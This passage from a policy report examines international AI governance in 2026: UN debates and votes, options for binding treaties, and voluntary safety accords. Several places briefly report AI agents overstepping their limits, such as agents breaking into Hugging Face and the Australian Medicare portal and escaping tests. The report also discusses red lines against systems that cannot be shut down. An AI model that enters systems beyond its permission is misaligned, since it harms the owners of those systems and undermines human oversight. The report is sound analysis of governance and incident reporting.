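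- **Clément Delangue**, head of Hugging Face, suggested that companies should have to share full records of what their agents did. He was more worried about a few companies and countries controlling powerful AI than about its power alone.

Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) is the main source for these proposals. All four speakers wanted better reporting of incidents, but they disagreed about who should see the details. Altman proposed secure channels that would limit information that could help attackers, while Delangue wanted much wider disclosure. Restrictions had already affected Delangue's company, which used a Chinese model to defend itself because comparable American tools refused more requests, Reuters reported.

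The executives had commercial interests at stake. One set of standards would be cheaper than dozens for a developer operating in many countries, and large companies can afford tests that might burden a smaller rival. Hugging Face benefits when companies publish their models. Even so, Altman told the Council that labs in San Francisco cannot make the most important decisions alone, according to Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026). In *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*, Roytburg (2026) contrasts the executives' appeal with Trump's speech the day before.

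The call by Bengio, the Panel's co-chair, for licensing may have made agreement harder. The Panel's reports must not prescribe policy, and the American delegation had already accused the Panel of exceeding the UN's mandate. Although Bengio made the call in a separate speech, it gives governments that distrust the Panel a new reason to see its science as a step towards regulation.

The Council's members disagreed on how to govern AI. The French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, urged states to write rules together within the UN and to set up a global system for governing AI. Michael Kratsios, speaking for the United States, said that rapid progress was no reason to pause and that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for solidarity and for equal attention to development and security. Russia's deputy ambassador agreed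 that humans must control AI, but said each state should decide how, and that international dialogue should take place between governments and by consensus.

The meeting was a briefing, in which invited speakers address the Council and its members respond without voting on a text. It created no rule, reporting system or deadline.

### The vote on Russia's draft

Two months later Russia introduced a draft resolution on AI in the General Assembly's Second Committee. According to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), which cites a UN press release, the text would confirm the UN's role in talks between states on how civilian AI can support development. The draft also concerns support for the Panel and the Dialogue, which is the main focus of the report by the Russian legal news agency RAPSI.

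The Committee approved the draft by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, EconoTimes reported. *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, gives 42 abstentions. The higher figure fits better with other votes reported from the same meeting, because it means 183 states took part, the same number as in a vote on sand and dust storms and one fewer than in a vote on trade.

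The Committee must have voted by the evening of 24 November in New York, because Sputnik had published the result by then. EconoTimes dates the vote to 25 November, but that is the date of the press release.

After the committee vote, the draft goes to the full Assembly, which is due to consider it in December 2026. There was no record of a plenary vote by 5 December. The same states vote in both bodies, so the draft will probably pass unless many of them change their votes.

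The Committee approved 12 of its 13 texts at this meeting by recorded vote, but the opposition in this case was unusually large. Only three states voted against the trade text, three against the text on sand and dust storms, and two against the Committee's text on digital technology a year earlier.

Russia's deputy ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, told Sputnik that the draft's supporters were countries that wanted to build their digital future without taking orders from "a handful of states and corporations". The vote did not divide countries that clearly. The Group of 77 has 134 members, so more than 50 developing countries did not vote for the draft, even if every vote in favour except Russia's came from the group.

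The delegations that explained themselves gave quite different reasons:

| Delegation | Position | Stated reason | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Against | The draft favours particular technologies and approaches | Substance |
| Ireland, for the EU | Against | The draft departs from an earlier commitment and tries to influence a separate UN digital process before governments have discussed it | Mostly procedure |
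| United Kingdom | Against | The text does not have consensus | Procedure |
| Canada, for itself, Australia and New Zealand | Against | Mainly procedural objections | Procedure |
| Zambia | Abstained | No secured money for poorer countries to take a meaningful part in the 2027 Dialogue | Substance |
| Mexico | In favour | Governments must respect the mandates that the Panel and the Dialogue already have | Procedure |
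| Cuba | Supportive | Developing countries need a real part in creating AI, using it and setting its rules | Substance |

Japan, Norway, Paraguay and Switzerland also voted against. Russia's answer to the procedural complaints was that its draft created no duplicate processes.

### Why supporters of the Dialogue voted against a text supporting it

Most of the draft's known opponents do not oppose the Dialogue itself. They joined the consensus on resolution 79/325 in 2025, and only the United States and Paraguay voted against appointing the Panel's members in February (AP, 2026). The EU and the United Kingdom participated actively in both processes.

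They were probably most worried about how the new wording could be used. UN negotiators often reuse phrases from earlier resolutions, because governments find it hard to reject words they have already accepted. A text that places the UN's work on AI within development could become the starting point for the common understandings that governments must seek in 2027. Delegations that want safety, human rights or outside participation to have the same weight as development would then have to argue for adding them. The EU's complaint about influencing another process too early, probably the review of the Compact, fits this explanation.

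The timing made this worse, because Mutryce Agatha Williams and Jihoon Cha had been co-chairs of the second Dialogue for less than six weeks when the Committee voted. Their consultations are supposed to find out what governments agree on, so a government could support them and still object to one member state putting forward its own text first.

Russia's sponsorship may have mattered as well, since many of the opponents are in serious conflict with Russia over Ukraine. But that cannot be the whole explanation, because China's AI resolution passed by consensus in 2024 with American support, despite the two countries' rivalry. Russia, by contrast, went ahead with a draft that 57 states opposed, although it had told the Security Council in September that dialogue on AI should proceed by consensus.

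The procedural objections are the easiest to deal with in 2027. Williams and Cha act for all member states and can start from the wording of resolution 79/325, which no government voted against. If the full Assembly adopts Russia's text by a similar margin, they would do better not to build on it, because its supporters could quote it as the Assembly's view and its opponents would answer that they had voted against it.

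A fairer procedure would not satisfy the United States, which objects to what the process might lead to. The United States could still let a short list of priorities pass, as it did with resolution 79/325 in August 2025, and say in the meeting that it does not accept global governance. But it has voted against AI texts more often since then, so the co-chairs need to find out early whether American diplomats would formally object or only state reservations.

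Zambia's abstention points to a more practical problem. Its government helped negotiate the Compact but doubts that poorer countries will be able to participate properly in the next meeting. Resolution 79/325 encourages donors to pay for travel, and governments that voted against Russia's draft for procedural reasons could show support for the Dialogue by contributing before May.

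## Whether the UN could adopt binding rules on AI safety

At the close of an AI safety summit in Barbados on 23 November 2026, Guterres asked governments to develop within a year a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). allAfrica (2026) reported him as saying that protections were still fragmented and governments were too often "playing catch-up". Such a framework could be a treaty or, like the Compact, a political agreement.

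Governments that want binding rules can negotiate a treaty under the General Assembly, act through the Security Council, create an agency with its own statute, or add a protocol to an existing treaty.

### A treaty negotiated under the General Assembly

Any member state can start this process by proposing a resolution to set up a negotiating committee. A simple majority of the states voting is normally enough to pass it. Delegates then draft the text, the Assembly adopts it, and each government decides whether to sign. The treaty binds a state only after that state and enough others have ratified it. In the United States, ratification normally requires the consent of two-thirds of the Senate.

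The UN Convention against Cybercrime began with a vote much like the 79 to 57 vote on Russia's AI draft. In December 2019 the Assembly approved a Russian proposal for a negotiating committee by 79 votes to 60, with 33 abstentions. Many opponents of the cybercrime talks took part anyway, since staying away would have left Russia and its supporters to write the text. The committee could adopt a text by a two-thirds majority if consensus failed, so no single state could block the result. The Assembly adopted the convention without a vote in December 2024.

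A divided start therefore does not rule out a treaty, but states have been slow to ratify the UN cybercrime convention. Propp (2026), in *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse*, counts 96 signatures but only three of the 40 ratifications the convention needs. The United States has not signed.

An Assembly majority can also produce a treaty that the most important states ignore. In 2017, 122 states adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which took effect in January 2021. No state with nuclear weapons has joined it.

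Negotiators can try to prevent this through the conditions for entry into force. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 agreement to phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, needed 11 ratifications from parties that together accounted for two-thirds of world consumption of those chemicals. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 went further by requiring 44 named states to ratify. It is still not in force because several of them, including the United States and China, have not ratified it.

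If an AI treaty needed ratification by countries holding two-thirds of computing power to take effect, the United States would have the same power to block it, given its dominant share of the largest AI clusters. If the treaty needed only a set number of ratifications, it could take effect much sooner, but most frontier developers might be outside it.

### A Security Council decision

A Security Council decision needs no ratification. Any Council member can propose a draft, which passes with nine votes out of fifteen if no permanent member vetoes it. To use its strongest powers, under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, the Council must first determine under Article 39 that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression.

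The closest model is Security Council resolution 1540, which the Council adopted unanimously in April 2004, about seven months after US President George W. Bush proposed it. It forbids all states to help non-state actors obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. States must also outlaw attempts by non-state actors to obtain these weapons, and control the relevant materials, borders and exports. A committee of the Council reviews national reports, but it cannot punish a state that does little to comply.

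A similar resolution on AI could require every state to criminalise the use of AI to build biological weapons, and to make developers protect their most capable models from theft. Regulating the developers through such a resolution would be harder. Resolution 1540 defines a non-state actor as a person or entity not acting under the lawful authority of a state. An AI company that follows its own country's laws would arguably fall outside that definition, so the Council would have to write new duties for lawful businesses. Many of these businesses are American or Chinese, and both governments can veto Council resolutions.

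The Council would also have to explain why AI threatens the peace. In 2004 it treated the spread of weapons as a threat in itself, so it could treat some uses of AI the same way. But the Center on International Cooperation's *Aware but Unwired*, published in September 2026, finds that the Council has done little to work out how AI fits Article 39. The Council also has no structured access to technical expertise on AI, and its permanent members do not agree enough to create a dedicated AI body.

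Since then, the Council's new informal group of experts on how technology affects peace and security has held its first meeting, on 18 November, according to UN News' *Security Council LIVE* (2026). The group could help members understand the evidence, but it cannot make rules.

Even a unanimous Security Council resolution would have a legitimacy problem, because fifteen governments would be making law for 193. Several states raised this objection in 2004. The objection would probably be stronger for AI, a general-purpose technology that hospitals and schools use, than for weapons that most states had already given up by treaty.

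### A new agency

To create an agency with inspectors, governments would have to negotiate and then ratify a treaty that serves as its statute, because a General Assembly vote is not enough.

The International Atomic Energy Agency began this way. US President Dwight Eisenhower proposed it to the Assembly in December 1953. The Assembly endorsed the idea a year later, and states approved the statute in October 1956. To take effect, the statute needed 18 ratifications, including at least three from a group of five: Canada, France, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States. This ensured that some of the leading nuclear countries would be members from the start, but that no single one could block the agency.

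When the International Atomic Energy Agency opened in 1957, it did few of the inspections it is now known for. Most countries accepted inspection of all their civilian nuclear material only under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970. An AI agency could develop in the same order, starting with research and technical help and gaining inspection powers through later agreements. But governments might never reach those agreements, and would then have only another advisory body alongside the Panel and the Office.

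### A protocol to an existing treaty

The parties to a treaty can add a protocol on a new subject without negotiating institutions from scratch. The protocol binds only the states that ratify it. The Montreal Protocol, for instance, built on a 1985 convention that set up cooperation on ozone research but did not limit any chemicals.

The cybercrime convention could serve as the parent treaty for a protocol on AI. The protocol could require states to make it an offence to deploy an AI agent recklessly if it then breaks into another organisation's computers. That would address the problem Australian prosecutors face in proving intent over the Medicare breach. But criminal law applies mainly after an incident, so the protocol would do little to make companies test their systems beforehand.

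The UN Cybercrime Convention is also not ready to support a protocol on AI. Its parties may adopt a protocol only once there are at least 60 of them, and three have ratified so far. In January 2026 governments failed to agree on rules of procedure for the parties' meetings, mainly because they disputed how much civil society may take part (Anjum and Abdalla, 2026, *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?*). Governments will meet in January 2027 to consider negotiating a first protocol. Propp warns that the meeting gives Russia another chance to promote state control of information, so many Western governments would be wary of adding AI to the agenda.

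The Biological Weapons Convention is a better fit for one danger, the use of AI to design pathogens. It has been in force since 1975 but has no system of inspections. Governments spent more than six years negotiating a protocol to create one, and the talks collapsed in 2001 when the United States rejected the draft.

### How long the precedents took

The table measures each process from the first formal mandate to entry into force, except for resolution 1540, which it measures from Bush's proposal.

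| Process | Start | Text adopted | In force | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution 1540 | September 2003 | April 2004 | April 2004 | 7 months |
| International Atomic Energy Agency | December 1954 | October 1956 | July 1957 | 2 years 8 months |
| Montreal Protocol | March 1985 | September 1987 | January 1989 | 3 years 9 months |
| Council of Europe AI convention | 2022 | May 2024 | No | More than 4 years so far |
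| UN Convention against Cybercrime | December 2019 | December 2024 | No | Nearly 7 years so far |
| Talks on autonomous weapons | November 2013 | No | No | 13 years so far |

AI can change a great deal in any of these periods except the first. The Panel cites a trend in which the length of the software tasks that AI agents can finish doubles every four to seven months. If that continued, the tasks would become 24 to 256 times as long in the 2 years and 8 months that the atomic agency took. A treaty that named specific tests or model sizes could be out of date before it took effect.

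The Montreal Protocol offers a partial solution to the difficulty of updating a treaty. Its parties can vote by a two-thirds majority, subject to further conditions, to tighten the limits on chemicals it already covers. The new limits then bind every party without another round of ratification. An AI treaty could put its general duties in the main text and its technical thresholds in an annex that the parties update by the same procedure. Many governments would resist this because they would have to accept in advance that others could change their obligations.

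In its present form, the Dialogue has neither the mandate nor the time to negotiate such a treaty. The committee that wrote the cybercrime convention held eight sessions of about two weeks each. At two days a year, the Dialogue would need around 40 years to meet for as long.

### The talks on autonomous weapons

The slowest process in the table concerns weapons that can select and attack targets without a human decision. Governments discuss them under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. The subject falls outside the mandates of the Panel and the Dialogue, but these are the longest-running UN talks on rules for AI.

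Guterres had wanted negotiations on a binding agreement to start by the end of 2026. Before the treaty's review conference in Geneva in November, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting them. In a video message, Guterres urged the delegates to work towards an instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions" (Deen, 2026, *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*).

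About 100 countries supported a mandate to negotiate binding rules on autonomous weapons, according to UN News, but they did not get one. The conference agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, ABC News reported in *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) attributes the result to Russia, while activists also blamed the United States. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that people could see the glass as half empty.

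This is largely because the forum's members decide by consensus, so one government can stop the others from even starting to negotiate. The same 100 countries could move the subject to the General Assembly and open talks by majority vote, as Russia did on cybercrime. That would produce a treaty text, but the states building the weapons might not join. A treaty on civilian AI would face less resistance from armed forces, but the leading powers also see frontier AI as a source of military strength, and the same model can have both civilian and military uses.

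### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The Council of Europe's convention does not yet bind anyone, because it is not in force. The main duties in the text, published by the Council of Europe (2024), fall on governments, which must take measures to:

- keep the development and use of AI consistent with human rights, and protect democratic processes from it
- ensure transparency, oversight and accountability for harm
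- give people whose rights an AI system has violated a way to complain and obtain a remedy
- assess and reduce risks, including by requiring tests before first use "where appropriate"
- consider whether some uses need a moratorium or ban.

Each party must also set up an independent oversight mechanism and report on its work within two years of joining. The parties meet to discuss problems and can make recommendations, but they have no inspectors and cannot impose penalties.

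The convention applies fully to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For other companies, a government may either apply the same principles or take "other appropriate measures". Norway chose the first option and Ukraine the second, according to *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* in the Dutch government's treaty database. The EU declared that it would apply the principles through its AI Act, so the convention adds little to the law that companies selling AI in Europe already have to follow.

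Governments do not have to apply the convention to activities that protect their national security, and it does not cover national defence. It also excludes research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The convention might therefore cover an internal AI agent that breaks into a health database during a test run, but a government could argue that it does not if the agent retrieved no personal data.

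Lawyers have criticised these limits. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) describes the national security clause as a blanket exemption and says unclear rules are especially risky because private companies develop so much AI. Francesca Fanucci of the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law told SecurityWeek that the principles are "so overbroad and fraught with caveats" that they may be hard to enforce. The criticism is fair, though the vague wording probably made it easier for governments with very different laws to sign.

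The convention has 21 signatories: the EU, 15 of the Council of Europe's member states, and Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay. China and India have not signed. The EU ratified the convention on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026), and in late October it was still the only signatory to have done so. The convention can take effect only after five ratifications, three of them from Council of Europe member states, and a waiting period of at least three months. Even if four more governments ratified in December 2026, it could not take effect before April 2027. Switzerland is one candidate, since a September conference in Zurich discussed its path to ratification (Council of Europe, *Framework Convention Marks Two Years*, 2026).

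The treaty would be difficult to extend worldwide. Once it is in force, a country that neither belongs to the Council of Europe nor helped draft the treaty can join only by invitation, and every existing party must agree. All parties must also accept any amendment. The treaty sets no specific duties for frontier AI, such as reporting serious incidents or keeping a highly autonomous system under control. Its parties could add these in a separate agreement, which the preamble allows for.

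### The call for red lines and the proposals for a treaty

On 22 September 2025 Maria Ressa, who later became co-chair of the Panel, announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the General Assembly. The French Center for AI Safety, The Future Society and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley launched it. More than 200 prominent people signed, including ten Nobel laureates and Yoshua Bengio, the Panel's other co-chair.

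The call asks governments to agree by the end of 2026 on international limits that AI must never cross, with "robust enforcement mechanisms". It does not set a definitive list of limits, but the organisers' examples include letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons, systems that copy or greatly improve themselves without human permission, and systems that people cannot shut down.

Governments had not started negotiating such an agreement by 5 December 2026, so they will almost certainly miss the deadline. The call may still have helped spread the idea, since civil society groups at the first Dialogue also asked for red lines. The call's main weakness is that some of the limits are hard to define. A ban on AI control of nuclear launches is fairly clear, but companies already use AI to write much of the code for new models, and a treaty would have to define when this becomes self-improvement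 without permission.

Other authors have worked out more detailed terms.

In May 2023 Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then leaders of OpenAI, proposed an international authority for the most powerful AI. It would oversee only systems above a set level of capability or computing power, inspecting them, requiring audits and testing compliance with safety standards.

In August 2023, Robert Trager, Ben Harack, Anka Reuel and colleagues proposed an International AI Organization to certify whether each country enforces common standards on civilian AI. National regulators would still supervise companies. Members would refuse to import goods made with AI from countries that fail certification, and could stop exporting AI chips to them.

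**A single developer.** In October 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed that a multinational consortium be the only body allowed to build the most advanced AI. Everyone else would have to stop building it, so this plan needs far more trust between governments than the other plans.

In November 2025, Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, published a draft agreement to limit AI training. Under the draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk, and monitor smaller ones. Countries would move AI chips into facilities that inspectors can watch, and would restrict some kinds of research.

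The certification plan fits the UN system best, because states are already responsible for the companies in their territory and no international body would need access to a company's models. Scher and colleagues address the danger of losing control of AI more directly, but leading companies already train models well above the limit they propose, and neither the American nor the Chinese government has shown any interest in stopping them.

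### Would the major powers agree?

Supporters of a treaty point out that rivals have made binding deals in worse times. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on the Non-Proliferation Treaty during the Vietnam War. In 1987 they agreed to destroy a whole class of missiles and to inspect each other's sites. These examples show that hostility alone does not prevent agreement, but both governments expected to gain from these deals. The Non-Proliferation Treaty let them keep their nuclear weapons while most other countries gave up the option.

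The United States and China share an interest in some narrow rules on AI. Neither wants terrorists to use a model to make a biological weapon, and in November 2024 their leaders agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. But a general limit on frontier models would require each government to restrain its own companies and trust the other to do the same.

American opposition is the largest immediate obstacle, but it may not last. If the Assembly started negotiations in late 2027 and worked as fast as the founders of the International Atomic Energy Agency, a treaty would take effect in mid-2030. Trump's term ends in January 2029, so a different administration may decide whether to join. This gives other governments a reason to start early, although a future president would still need 67 Senate votes to join if all senators voted.

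The General Assembly could adopt a treaty despite a veto in the Security Council. But a major AI power can achieve much the same result as a veto by not joining the treaty, since it would then not apply to the most important AI companies.

Checking compliance is a more technical problem. Inspectors can find a large data centre by its electricity use and chip purchases, but they cannot tell from outside whether its computers are training a dangerous model or running a harmless service. In a 2025 paper, Mauricio Baker and colleagues described six largely independent ways to verify compliance, including security features built into chips, separate monitoring devices and protection for whistleblowers. They concluded that countries could eventually verify an agreement, but that engineers had yet to build or properly test much of the technology.

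Governments could adopt some rules before that work is finished, such as a duty to criminalise certain misuse or to warn a country whose systems an AI agent has entered. Making larger promises this early is riskier. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly ran a huge biological weapons programme, which the treaty had no inspectors to discover. Verification also needs an agreed standard. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that Guterres asked the Security Council on 24 November for common methods to evaluate the risks of frontier AI. Until governments have them, inspectors could check how much computing power a company uses more reliably than whether its model is safe.

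### Do the rules have to be universal?

Guterres warned in September that the world cannot afford a "race to the bottom on AI safety", according to the Jamaica Gleaner's *UN chief urges global AI cooperation* (2026). If only some countries had strict rules, companies could move to the others. Universal rules would remove that option, and the UN is the obvious place to negotiate them.

For now, relocating is harder for a frontier developer than this argument implies. The developer would need a very large supply of chips and electricity in the new country, and the United States restricts the export of advanced chips. It would also have to follow EU rules to sell in the EU. Market rules do less to constrain a model that a company uses only internally, and relocation will become easier as more countries build large data centres. The case for universal rules is therefore likely to grow stronger.

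The concentration of computing power supports arguments both for and against a UN treaty. The United States and China have most of the largest computing clusters, so an agreement between them would cover most frontier training. Opponents of a treaty can therefore argue that 193 governments do not need to negotiate one. But a bilateral agreement would leave other countries dependent on limits they had no part in setting. Those countries would be more likely to help enforce rules on chip sales or incident reporting if they had a say in them and received something in return, such as access to AI for development.

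The Non-Proliferation Treaty suggests how the two approaches could work together. In 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts to a disarmament committee in Geneva. Other countries obtained changes, including stronger promises on peaceful nuclear energy and disarmament, and in June 1968 the General Assembly endorsed the text by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions. Nearly every country eventually joined.

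## Whether the UN could coordinate practical safety measures without a treaty

In autumn 2026, governments and companies made several promises on AI safety that did not need ratification. The United States and China agreed to warn each other about AI incidents, and six American companies promised to hire outside auditors. Neither arrangement runs through the UN. The UN could try to organise similar measures for more countries, but governments and companies would have to be willing to make specific promises.

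### Which existing promises are specific enough

The table shows whether the Compact and three agreements made outside the UN meet the test for an operational commitment (who must do what, by when, and how others can check).

| Commitment | Who must act | What they must do | By when | How others can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compact: human oversight of AI (2024) | Governments in general | "Promote" it | No date | No agreed measure; a general review in 2027 |
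| Compact: the Panel and the Dialogue (2024) | Governments, through the General Assembly | Create both bodies | No date for the bodies themselves | Anyone can see whether they exist |
| Seoul commitments (May 2024) | 20 named companies | Publish a safety framework and follow it | February 2025 for the framework | Anyone can read the frameworks, but nobody has the job of checking that companies follow them |
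| US-China arrangement (September 2026) | The two governments | Hold talks and set up a channel for AI incidents | November 2026 for the next talks; no public date for the channel | No public check |
| White House Accord (September 2026) | Six named companies | Form a safety team, hire an auditor, set internal controls, hold a board review | 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 | An auditor the company hires and a committee of its own board |

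Sixteen companies made the Seoul commitments at the 2024 AI summit and four joined later. They included developers from China, France, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United States. Each promised that before the next summit, in Paris, it would publish a framework explaining which risks it would consider intolerable and what it would do if a model came close to posing them. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft all published theirs shortly before the Paris meeting, which suggests that the deadline helped. By the end of 2025 the evaluator METR counted 12 companies with a published framework.

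Outsiders had more trouble judging whether companies kept to what they had written. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking the commitments by releasing its Gemini 2.5 Pro model without promptly publishing details of its safety tests. Google said it was keeping its promises. The commitments did not name anyone who could settle the dispute.

### The US-China arrangement

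Trump and Xi agreed on the incident channel during Xi's state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026. In New York, economic officials had already discussed early warnings of AI threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. The two governments also set up regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes their announcements, which are nearly identical, except that the American one calls AI "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term.

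On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also wanted either side to be able to warn the other promptly about a serious incident involving its own models. A week later, neither government had publicly explained who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, and EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that the threshold for sending one was also unclear.

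The two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). This is broader than the 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons, but it doesn't specify how much a human must do. During the same trip, Trump rejected global regulation of AI while Xi called for cooperation on safety (Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026)).

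The American government is therefore willing to cooperate with its main rival on a narrow safety problem, as long as no international body is in charge. A private channel lets officials send a warning without first deciding what to tell the public. But no other country can use it, and outsiders cannot tell whether either side has kept its promise.

### The White House Accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the Accord with Trump on 29 September 2026. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) describes four layers of protection: internal controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight. Basu (2026) summed up the terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The Accord is voluntary, though it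 leaves room for later federal legislation.

The original text had no dates. Officials and companies agreed on dates at a meeting on 3 December, and *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them.

By 31 December 2026, each company is to:

- form an internal team to monitor model safety
- hire an external auditor
- announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls.

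Each company is to have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. It will also "aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

The controls should ensure, among other things, that models do not "access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. OpenAI's agents recently did this to Hugging Face and the Australian Medicare portal, so the Accord addresses a problem that has already occurred.

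The Accord states who must act and by when more clearly than the other agreements in the table, but its provision for checking compliance is weak. A company can meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor, and Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The published deadlines also do not require auditors to report to the public or to a foreign government whose systems a model has entered. The six signatories do not include Amazon or Microsoft, which both made the Seoul commitments, or any company from outside the United States.

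### What Guterres proposed

On 22 September, Guterres told the General Assembly that the countries leading in AI must share information on emerging safety risks, and he called for a multilateral framework to manage them. In Barbados on 23 November, he asked governments to develop the framework within a year. The next day he asked the Security Council to support common baselines for frontier systems and common methods to evaluate and verify risks. He also wanted the framework to have "credible and independent oversight", Xinhua reported. None of the proposals yet specifies which governments must do what.

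**Sharing information on safety risks** requires governments that have it and are free to pass it on. The American testing centre has agreements with five leading developers, and the EU's AI Office can demand documents, so both know much more than the UN. In a statement from the 3 December meeting in Washington, officials and companies repeated the US government's assessment that recent discoveries by AI companies about cryptography do "not present an immediate and widespread threat", The Jerusalem Post reported. Banks and ministries everywhere rely on the same kinds of encryption, but most governments have to accept the assessment without seeing the evidence. The UN could ask Washington to brief them on that evidence, but it could not produce the assessment itself.

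Common baselines would set minimum requirements for all frontier developers, such as testing an agent in a sealed environment or protecting a model from theft. Someone would first have to define a frontier system, which the EU and Korea already do differently. The best starting point may be the minimum internal standards that the six companies that signed the Accord should have by the end of January. If the companies publish them, the Panel could compare them in a thematic brief without recommending any, and governments could then decide which parts should apply everywhere. Otherwise, diplomats will have to start from the EU's code of practice and the frameworks that followed the Seoul summit.

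Common evaluation methods mainly require people who know how to test models, access to the models, and enough computing power. Several national institutes have all three. The Office has none of them, and the Panel has only some members who are experts in the field.

**A framework with independent oversight** is the most political of the proposals. The General Assembly could adopt one as a recommendation, and governments could review each other's progress, much as they do on money laundering. But overseeing companies requires someone who can inspect them. Guterres compared AI with aviation, medicine and nuclear energy, which earned public trust because their makers were held accountable for safety. National authorities do most of the licensing and inspecting in all three fields, so his comparison supports stronger national regulators, with the UN helping them work to similar standards, more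 than it supports a UN inspectorate.

### An incident-reporting channel

Urgent incident reports can help a victim close a security hole before the damage spreads, and a permanent record of past incidents lets developers and regulators learn from them. Both need a shared definition of an incident. Urgent reports also need a secure channel and someone in each country who will read them at any hour.

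A working system would go through these steps:

1. A developer, victim or researcher notices that an AI system has caused harm or escaped its limits.
2. The developer rates how serious the incident is on a shared scale.
3. The developer warns its national authority and the owner of the affected system.
4. The national authority warns its counterpart in any other country affected.
5. Technical staff exchange details and fix the weakness.
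6. The authority later adds a version without secrets to a shared collection.

The Medicare breach would have tested almost every step. Most of the delay came before OpenAI told anyone in the Australian government. A channel between governments could not have shortened that delay, because it depends on a company reporting the incident first. The warning then sat in a public inbox, which a proper contact list would have prevented. The US-China channel would not have helped, because Australia is not part of it.

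A shared scale would help settle which AI incidents count as serious. In 1990 the International Atomic Energy Agency and the OECD's nuclear agency created a seven-level scale for nuclear events. Countries use it voluntarily, through officers they appoint. It gives people in any country a rough idea of what "level 5" means. An AI scale would be harder to write. Engineers can measure radiation, but experts may disagree about how to rate an AI agent that breaks out of a test and does no damage.

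The system could also fail because it receives too many reports or too few. Officials will stop reading carefully if companies must report every odd action by an agent, and a company's lawyers will look for reasons not to file a report that could expose it to a lawsuit. Aviation authorities reduce underreporting by protecting people who promptly report certain mistakes, but legislators would have to decide how far to extend such protection to a company whose agent has broken into a hospital's computers.

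Officials may also not know at first whether an incident is civilian. A government that finds an AI agent in its network may suspect a foreign intelligence service. The Dialogue and the Panel cannot discuss military AI, so officials would need another way to discuss the incident until they knew more. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that when the United States and China agreed to the AI channel, they also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, which is useful for such cases.

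The OECD is better placed than the UN to supply the definition. In February 2025 it published a common reporting framework for AI incidents with 29 criteria, seven of them mandatory. Tanner and colleagues report continuing efforts to get more organisations to use the OECD's incident classification. Participants in their July discussion worried that different reporting methods would make incidents impossible to compare across jurisdictions, and noted that California and New York had already coordinated their definitions.

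The OECD also runs the reporting framework of the Hiroshima AI Process, which the G7 began in 2023. Companies answer a common set of questions about how they manage risk, and the OECD publishes the answers. Twenty organisations took part in the first round in 2025. Reporting is voluntary, relies on companies' own accounts and covers their usual practices, so it cannot replace urgent alerts. An update in May 2026 added more sources of data. G7 leaders did not mention the process in the texts they adopted a month later, which suggests it has little political momentum.

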